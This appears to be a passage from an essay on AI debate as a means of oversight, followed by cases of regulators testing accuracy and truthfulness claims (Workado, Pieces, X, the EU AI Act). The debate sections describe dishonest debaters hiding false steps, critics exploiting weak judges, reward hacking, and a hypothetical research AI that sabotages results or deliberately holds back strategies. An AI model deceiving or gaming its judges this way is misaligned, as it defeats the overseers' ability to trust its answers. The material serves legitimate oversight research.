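The paper's best-known result is that a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any question in a class called PSPACE by watching a debate. PSPACE covers everything a computer can work out with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Formally, the judge's steps and the computer's memory may each grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

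Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong one, and Alice has to do the same for that half. After about 20 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge has to test whether it is prime.

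The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move, and that the judge never errs on the small question at the end. In the prime example, Bob must know which half contains the false figure, so he has to be able to count the primes himself. Irving and colleagues call such results "analogies only" and do not expect real systems to match them.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes a small experiment in which two programs took turns revealing pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit to a judge that could see nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The programs could choose which pixels to show but could not falsify them, whereas people and chatbots can invent evidence.

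### How true statements can produce a wrong answer

A debate can reach a wrong answer even if nobody lies. Kovařík and Carey evaluate debate designs by how far the winning answer is from the truth. They study a simple version in which debaters may only reveal true facts and the judge will hear only a limited number of them. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

Suppose a bridge has passed eight of its ten inspections, and a judge has to estimate the share it passed. The judge knows none of the results and starts by assuming that each was equally likely to be a pass or a fail. Two debaters take turns revealing one result each. The one who wants a low estimate reveals the two failures first, and the other reveals only passes.

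| Results the judge hears | Judge's final estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 8 | 70% |
| 10 | 80% |

If the judge stops after four results, a debater who gives the true answer, 80 per cent, loses to one who answers 50 per cent. The judge in this model treats the results as if they were drawn at random, although the debaters chose them. A judge who took that into account could do better, but would have to guess what each side was leaving out.

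### The argument that nobody could refute

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, and the researchers kept changing the rules.

| What the dishonest side did | How the rules changed |
|---|---|
| Avoided giving precise answers | Each side states a set of claims, and the debate moves to one disputed claim |
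| Made claims that were true but misleading together | Debaters can argue about which answer the claims support |
| Changed the meaning of an ambiguous statement | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater who made it |
| Kept returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs part of the debater's score |

Even after all these changes, a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a few false steps, hidden so well that neither side knew where they were. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about an honest argument. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has only a 1% chance of finding it.

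Barnes and Christiano illustrate this "obfuscated argument" with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime can pick a number X and claim that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. In this case a judge might notice that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, but the physics arguments contained no such clue.

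The researchers called their earlier hope for debate "overly optimistic" and identified the assumption that had failed, which was that an honest debater could find the flaw in a false argument. They concluded that a debate can be trusted only if the argument is small enough to search or sound enough to hold despite a few mistakes. They therefore classified the failure as a breakdown rather than bad luck, and they published it before they had a solution, writing "We don't have a fix".

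The committee at Moody's, by contrast, had worried about even hinting that its model had a bug. But Barnes and Christiano had no customers or share price to protect, and a researcher can gain credit for discovering a flaw. They had also described debate as a game that rested on an untested claim, so admitting the flaw didn't break a promise. Describing debate as a procedure may explain their openness, but their circumstances could explain it equally well.

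### A debater who only has to doubt

One early response was to make debaters write out their whole argument. This removed the problem but also gave up the main advantage of debate, which is that a judge needs to look at only a small part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what the second debater has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
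2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that claim, until it reaches one simple enough for a person to judge.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice has hidden a mistake so well that even she can't find it, Bob can give low probabilities to many of her claims, and she can't reliably say which of those probabilities are wrong. Bob can provably do this with not much more computing power than Alice has. On average, her guesses about his errors are then little better than chance, so she gains almost nothing by lying.

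Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice, so small changes in the probabilities must not greatly affect the conclusion of her argument. The researchers call this property stability. Suppose an argument has 21 independent steps, all of which must be true. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being true, the conclusion has a 65 per cent chance. If Bob lowers the chance for each step to 95 per cent, the chance for the conclusion falls to 34 per cent. If only a majority of the steps had to be true, the conclusion would be almost certain in both cases.

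Alice therefore loses, on average, whenever she can find only unstable arguments, even if her answer is true. The method errs on the side of rejecting answers, and nobody knows how many important questions have a stable argument. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plainer account of the protocol, explains that enough independent pieces of evidence guarantee stability. A judge may have trouble telling whether evidence is independent, as consensus among models shows.

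According to a footnote in the July 2026 revision, an earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected the error. The footnote also describes how the new definition differs. Many companies disclose less than this about faults in their products.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, Barnes praised the technical work but called "avoiding obfuscation" in the title "a bit misleading", and said she believed the authors would change it. Irving replied that he agreed. In a later comment, Barnes added that the protocol does not solve the examples she had published in 2020. A year later, the revised paper has the same title, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" obfuscation.

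### Rejecting fragile arguments

Four of the same researchers later simplified the game in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob now either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, in which case she loses, or picks one of her smaller claims to examine.

Suppose Alice says a claim is true because most of the 99 papers on it are correct and support it. If she says 66 do and she is wrong about the majority, the real number is at most 49, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrong or don't support the claim. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of these by picking from the 66 at random. If she says only 50 papers are correct and support the claim, a single miscounted paper would remove the majority, and Bob's chance of finding one could be as low as one in 50. Under the new rules, he can reject the argument based on 50 papers without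 checking any of them.

The researchers measure sensitivity with a number, ρ (rho, here unrelated to correlation), which is about 4 when Alice claims two-thirds of the papers. If her answer is false and the debate goes through d levels of smaller claims, the chance of catching her is at least

1 ÷ ρᵈ.

With a ρ of 4 and three levels, a single debate has a one in 64 chance of catching her. Running the debate 300 times would raise that chance to about 99 per cent, while an exhaustive check would have to cover 99³ (about 970,000) claims.

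This guarantee applies to every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average and allows failures on a small fraction of questions. Honesty is also each side's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better with the same kind of argument if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions and taking their answers.

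But the proof assumes those answers are true. If people share a false belief about the small claims at the end, an honest Alice can lose. Like the default rate behind S&P's Australian AAA rating, the 99 per cent is only as reliable as the assumptions in the model. Unlike S&P, Li and colleagues state those assumptions as conditions of the theorem, where any reader can question them.

### A safety case with its gaps marked

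A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an imaginary AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. Most of the paper's authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. To make the safety case, the company would have to establish four claims.

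| Claim | What is missing or could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible | Nobody knows how to rule out that the system is deliberately avoiding some winning strategies |
| A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small, stated fraction of cases | Obfuscated arguments may win, or human judges may share a bias |
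| The error rate will not rise above a fixed limit once the system is in use | The company must keep retraining the system, and often enough |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | The argument works only where a few mistakes do little damage |

The sketch uses the phrase "truth-finding process" for an imaginary procedure, M, rather than for debate itself. M would explore every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about each, which would take far too much computation to run. To trust a debate, the company must show that the debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and separately that M's answers are mostly true. Buhl and colleagues list reasons why they might not be. For example, a debater could use one word in two senses in different parts of an argument, and judges who see only the last step would miss it.

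The sketch leaves some of the boxes for evidence blank and states that nobody could yet use it to make a strong argument. It comes close to the best form of the procedural description, which gives an error rate, the conditions under which that rate holds, and a list of ways the mechanism could fail. But the error rate is still a symbol, ε (epsilon), because nobody has measured it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the wider field of AI safety cases for borrowing the name, but not the practice, from industries such as aviation. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The paper argues that AI researchers tend to use one to justify a finished system just before deployment. A list of assumptions is not much use after a failure unless somebody is responsible for checking them.

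### Training with a critic

An AI model trained to satisfy another model acting as judge may learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this.

Researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the trained model also played a critic that attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

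| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the ordinary method and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues give more weight to the fact that accuracy then stayed near its peak. Without the critic, accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. A developer working on questions with no answer key would see the rise in approval but not the fall in accuracy.

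The method was stable only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will produce this behavior unless something restrains the players. The limit has a drawback, since a critic may need more words to explain a subtle error. The researchers also tried rewarding a critic for persuading the judge of the truth, but it improved only slowly. Refuting a lie was evidently not easy with this judge, even on mathematics problems with a single right answer.

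*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a worse result from training models to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long texts. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that revealed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and how models learn, and say the experiment's small scale was not the only cause. That claim is hard to judge because the models had about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Guan and Hou also rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities, while in the theory it gains whatever the prover loses.

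### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model decide if a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems are correct. They did no training. In the comparison condition, the stronger model argued for its own answer with no critic to reply.

Debate raised the judge's score in three of the five pairs of models tested, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairs.

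In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were testimony. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges had done its own checking 67 to 82 per cent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 per cent of the time with one. Adding a critic can therefore make a judge less careful, and a user who knows only that "two sides argue" would be unaware of this.

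A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds changed few verdicts. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an operator could run the same two checks before relying on a debate.

### Human and AI judges compared

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for the five experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In the basic debate experiment, each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the subject.

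Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In another experiment, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, and accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is modest, since guessing would give 50 per cent. The percentages suggest a group of 92 people, which would give a standard error of about 5 points, so these judges may have ended up no better than chance. More confident judgements were more often correct. In a larger pool of judgements made after debates, 61.3 per cent were correct. Counting only those with a confidence rating of at least 85 out of 100 raised this to 75 per cent, but excluded nearly three-quarters of the judgements. An operator could use such a rule to decide when to abstain.

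AI judges had mixed results. When the researchers gave them no false beliefs to start with, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Claude's drop may be due to chance, but Gemma's almost certainly isn't. The AI judges usually started with higher scores than the people did, which left less room for debate to improve their scores and more room for it to lower them.

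Another finding bears on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. When three copies of the same model judged a debate together, an outnumbered judge gave in 25.8 per cent of the time when it was right, but 17.7 per cent of the time when it was wrong. On panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were wrong. Neither result shows that truth always has the advantage.

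### The courtroom comparison

Common-law courts settled disputes through a contest long before anyone proposed AI debate. Each side presents evidence and questions the other side's witnesses, and a judge or jury decides. The rules guarantee only that each side can ask questions, though many people regard cross-examination as a way of getting at the truth.

Debates between AI systems and criminal trials both work best when the two sides are evenly matched. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's account asked what happens if one debater knows where a flaw is and the other doesn't. Irving replied that the two need similar knowledge, and that a stronger model could win with arguments its opponent can't answer. Criminal defendants can face a similar disadvantage. The prosecution may call a forensic analyst when the defence can't afford an expert. If the analyst exaggerates how rarely two samples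 match by chance, a lawyer who doesn't know the science may not challenge the false claim, even though the court has followed its procedure.

Faith in cross-examination could also delay other safeguards. A court that expects the opposing lawyer to expose bad science has less reason to ask whether anyone has measured a laboratory method's error rate. The same delay could occur, though, because testing a method is expensive and courts often follow earlier decisions. An AI company could make a similar mistake by cancelling its random checks because a critic model rarely flags a problem.

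Supporters of adversarial trials can answer that trials have purposes besides finding the truth. A trial also lets the accused reply and prevents the state from controlling all the evidence. Courts deliberately let some guilty people go free so that they convict fewer innocent ones, much as prover-estimator debate rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones. An official who both investigates and decides can also be wrong, and nobody is responsible for arguing the other side. If the contest is unequal, a court can keep it and pay for a defence expert.

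Unlike courts, AI developers can run thousands of debates on questions with known answers, then replace the judge and run them again. Carro and colleagues begin their paper with a saying among trial lawyers that jury selection decides the case, and in their experiments the effect of a debate depended heavily on who was judging.

### No public record of failures in use

Debate has no long public record of failures in use, so nobody can yet compare how its operators handle failures with how pollsters or rating agencies do. Li and colleagues cite a similar method already used in AI development, large-scale training for mathematics in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

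Outsiders would find it hard to recognise a failure of debate training. In the original proposal, a trained system can answer a question directly, with no debate for the user to read. If the answer is wrong, the user can't tell whether a judge rewarded similar mistakes during training. The developer could investigate only if it had kept the debates and the judge's decisions.

It is also unclear how a company would describe debate to customers. Researchers already describe it in terms of truth, usually with qualifications. A talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website is titled *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, but the speaker calls it a "hope" that every answer people rely on will rest on something a person fully understood.

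## How regulators treat claims of accuracy and truth

If a company advertises a debate system as "95 per cent accurate", a US regulator can ask for the tests behind the figure. Before assessing a claim that the system "seeks the truth", the regulator has to decide what a buyer would take that to mean. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, said in a 1983 policy statement that it generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggeration, or puffery, and that accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline.

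Advertisers in the United States also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The FTC can therefore act against a company that advertised an accuracy figure without good evidence, and it doesn't have to prove the figure false.

### A detector with "98 per cent accuracy"

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, offered a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI system had written a text. Until June 2024, the company claimed on its website that the tool was 98 per cent accurate on writing from ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots. It also presented false alarms as a feature, boasting that the detector was so good that it would flag human writing that sounded robotic.

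According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3 per cent figure from the students' results on academic writing, and did not test the model on the marketing copy and other plain text that its customers usually submitted. The students had also published results for non-academic text, on which the model was at best 74.5 per cent accurate and caught only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written material.

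In its April 2025 press release announcing the case, the FTC confused the last two figures. It gave the detector's accuracy on general text as 53 per cent, but that figure is the share of AI-written text that the detector caught. The table shows the difference for 1,000 texts, assuming that both figures come from the same test and that AI wrote half of the texts.

| Who wrote the text | Detector says "AI" | Detector says "human" |
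|---|---|---|
| AI (500 texts) | 266 | 234 |
| A person (500 texts) | 21 | 479 |

The detector classifies 745 texts correctly, of which 266 are AI-written and 479 are human-written. A coin toss would also catch about half of the AI-written texts, but it would wrongly flag about 250 human writers instead of 21.

Even so, the detector could do a lot of harm in a school. If AI wrote only 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector would catch about 53 of them and wrongly flag about 38 of the other 900, so roughly four in ten accusations would be false. A teacher can't work that out from a single accuracy figure, whether it is 98 per cent, 74.5 or 53.

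### What Workado had to do

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making any claim about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence". Such evidence consists of tests or studies that qualified people carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Workado must keep the test data, its reasons for thinking the data suit the product's expected uses, and any analysis of the results, such as a table like the one above. It must also record how it kept training examples out of the test. These requirements address the main fault in the 98 per cent claim, which was that the figure came from a different kind of text.

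Workado paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order lasts 20 years and requires the company to email its subscribers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance for several years. The email says that the company lacked proof for its figure but omits what the students had measured, so someone who had trusted the detector too much would learn to doubt it but not by how much. Students whose teachers had used the detector would not get the email unless they were subscribers themselves.

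The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), an earlier account of the settlement, describes a provision requiring Workado to post a statement of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although its first section still refers to one by name. The FTC also turned down two requests from campaign groups. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, asked for independent tests of the detector, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for Workado to publish how effective the tool was. The FTC replied that evidence could include independent testing and that the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint.

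Workado can therefore comply by giving no figure. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), also notes that standards of evidence for AI performance are still developing, which gives cautious companies another reason to stay vague.

### One severe error in 100,000

Texas had already challenged a much bolder figure from Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals an AI system for summarising patients' records. According to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), the company advertised a rate of "critical" or "severe" hallucinations (confident but false statements) of less than 0.001 per cent, or fewer than one in 100,000.

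A company would need a very large test to support such a claim. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the chance of seeing no severe errors in n outputs would be

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

This falls to 5 per cent when n is about 300,000. Pieces would have had to check that many outputs and find no severe errors to be 95 per cent confident in its figure. At one minute each, the checks would take 5,000 hours.

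The calculation also depends on what counts as an output. If the rate applied to sentences and each summary had 20 of them, 15,000 summaries would be enough. But a rate just under one in 100,000 sentences would allow a severe error in nearly one summary in 5,000. Whoever decides which errors are "severe" can also change the rate.

The settlement requires Pieces to define any such metric it advertises and explain how it calculated the figure. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the state imposed none. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that its hallucination rate was accurate. It also argued that the industry had no agreed way of classifying hallucinations. If so, hospitals could not have compared its rate with a competitor's, even if both companies had counted honestly.

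### "Verified" accounts on X

The European Commission's case against X concerned the word "verified". Twitter's blue checkmark once meant that the company had confirmed who was behind a prominent account. After Elon Musk bought the company, anyone could pay for one. X said openly that the mark came with a subscription, but still called subscribers "verified".

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which sets rules for online platforms. According to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*, €45 million of this was for X's paid "verified" checkmark, and the rest was for failing to provide data to researchers and information about advertisements to the public. The Dutch regulator ACM points out that the act does not require platforms to verify users. X broke the rules by implying that it had verified them. X explained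 the subscription, but this did not change the ordinary meaning of "verified".

The European Commission did not publish its decision, as Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* explains. Outsiders could read the reasoning only because the document appeared on the website of a US congressional committee.

X had 60 working days to deal with the checkmark, according to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. It now calls the subscribers "Premium" users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but says on its help page that otherwise "It's business as usual." In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plans on advertising and research data but did not mention the checkmark in its announcement. According to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its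 stand against X*, X paid the fine but is asking an EU court to annul it, and the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X.

X's remedy offers an unusually good opportunity to study how a description affects trust. X changed the mark's name only in Europe and kept the mark itself and the way to get it the same. Researchers could measure how much people inside and outside Europe trusted posts from marked accounts before and after the change. News of the fine could distort the comparison, since Europeans probably saw more of it.

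### Accuracy figures under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes some companies state how accurate their systems are, rather than only punishing false claims. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy. Under this rule, a provider in Workado's position would have had to explain that the 98 per cent figure applied to academic abstracts.

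Few of the mechanisms sold as truth-finding count as high-risk. The act's list includes systems that help police assess the reliability of evidence and systems that help judges research facts and law. It leaves out general fact-checkers on social networks and AI detectors for marketing copy. The instructions for a high-risk system go to the organisation that uses it, so a suspect whose evidence the software rated unreliable may never see the accuracy figure.

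The act sets no minimum accuracy, and for most of the listed uses the provider assesses its own compliance. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small firms. In the original act, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

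### "Truth-seeking" as a condition of purchase

The US government has turned "truth-seeking", a vague promise, into a contract term. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. To meet the first, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

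Under the December 2025 guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, vendors show compliance mainly with documents. These include an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and limitations, and guidance for users. Vendors must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as test results. An agency could test part of a model's truthfulness by asking it 1,000 factual questions and checking whether its stated confidence matched how often it was right, but the guidance sets no pass mark for truthfulness.

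If a model fails, the agency gives the vendor a reasonable time to fix it, and can then end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. That is a stronger remedy than the one Workado faced, but an agency would have trouble proving a breach from a few false answers, because every language model gives some. Without an agreed error rate, either side could describe the same answers as a breakdown or as expected errors.

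The order also lets vendors show they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing a model's system prompt. An agency that relies on disclosure would need to check that the published prompt is the one in use, which was not always the case with Grok.

### Promises about safeguards

The FTC has begun to examine what AI companies told the public about safety. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

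A subpoena is a request for evidence, so these inquiries do not show that either company misled anyone. If the FTC brings a case, a specific promise such as "we test every model for this danger before release" will probably be easier to enforce than a general one such as "we take safety seriously". The same distinction applied to Standard & Poor's promises about its ratings.

### A standard for truthful AI

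In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lukas Finnveden and colleagues proposed that society hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness that would in some ways be stricter than the one for people. Most human falsehoods are legal, partly because it is difficult to prove that someone meant to deceive. Courts would find it even harder to establish what an AI system "believes", so Evans and colleagues proposed judging the statement instead of the intention.

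One proposed standard starts by prohibiting "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that a system could feasibly have known were unacceptably likely to be false. A checker would be negligent if it rejected a correct dose when it had access to the current dosing table, but not if it repeated a mistake that every medical authority had made. The standard therefore allows for errors that nobody could reasonably have avoided, which a promise of truth does not.

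Evans and colleagues suggest two kinds of institution to enforce a standard of truthfulness. One would test systems before release and certify those that meet the standard. The other would hear complaints about particular statements after release and decide whether they were negligent falsehoods. Developers would also train systems to be truthful, using carefully chosen examples and human feedback.

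The obvious objection is that somebody must then rule on what is true. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. Even honest evaluators would often disagree, as the professional fact-checkers did when they rated posts alongside Grok. The result of a complaint could therefore depend on who heard it.

The executive order shows the political risk. It requires truthfulness and also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that threatens truthfulness, so the government setting the test has already taken a side in a political argument. Supporters can reply that a buyer may choose what it pays for, and that the order leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else, but they could not defend a standard that covered the whole market in this way.

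Limiting the standard to questions with accepted answers would help. The FTC could act against Workado without a theory of truth because a tester knows who wrote each text. Pharmacists can agree on most drug doses. For disputed claims, a regulator could require the operator to state what it measured, for example that its verdicts match those of a named panel 80 per cent of the time. Users could then decide whether to trust the panel.

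### Three ways to regulate

These cases suggest three designs that a regulator could use for oversight mechanisms in general.

| Design | Closest example | What users learn | How an operator could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban unsupported claims | The FTC's order against Workado | Only what the operator chooses to advertise | Replace the figure with a slogan |
| Require published error rates | The EU's accuracy duty for high-risk AI | How often the mechanism is wrong under stated conditions | Test it on easy cases |
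| Certify the mechanism | The testing body that Evans and colleagues propose | That it passed somebody's test | Train it for the test, or change it afterwards |

Banning unsupported claims is the design that requires the least work from the regulator, which needs to act only when a claim looks doubtful. It also fits existing law and does not require an official to decide what is true. But an operator can avoid the ban by replacing "98 per cent accurate" with "truth-seeking", which tells users less.

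Published error rates close that gap, since the operator has to give a figure whatever its slogan says. The cost is moderate. To measure an error rate of about 5 per cent to within one percentage point, an operator needs to score

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

randomly chosen verdicts. It would need a similar number for each kind of claim that it reported separately, and fresh samples when the model changed. A small company might struggle with 20 categories, but it could begin with the ones where mistakes do most harm. The regulator would have to specify how to choose the sample and which errors to count, or operators would repeat the mistakes of Workado and Pieces.

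Certification makes the most sense when a mistake can hurt someone before anyone notices it, as with a drug dose. Patients can't interpret a table of error rates in an emergency, and an independent tester may find faults that the operator would prefer not to look for. But official approval can make people rely on a mechanism more than its record justifies, as it did with credit ratings.

For most checking tools, publishing the error rate and banning unsupported claims would probably do more good than issuing a certificate. A regulator that does certify a medical checker should publish the error rate it found and require a new test whenever the operator changes the model or its instructions.
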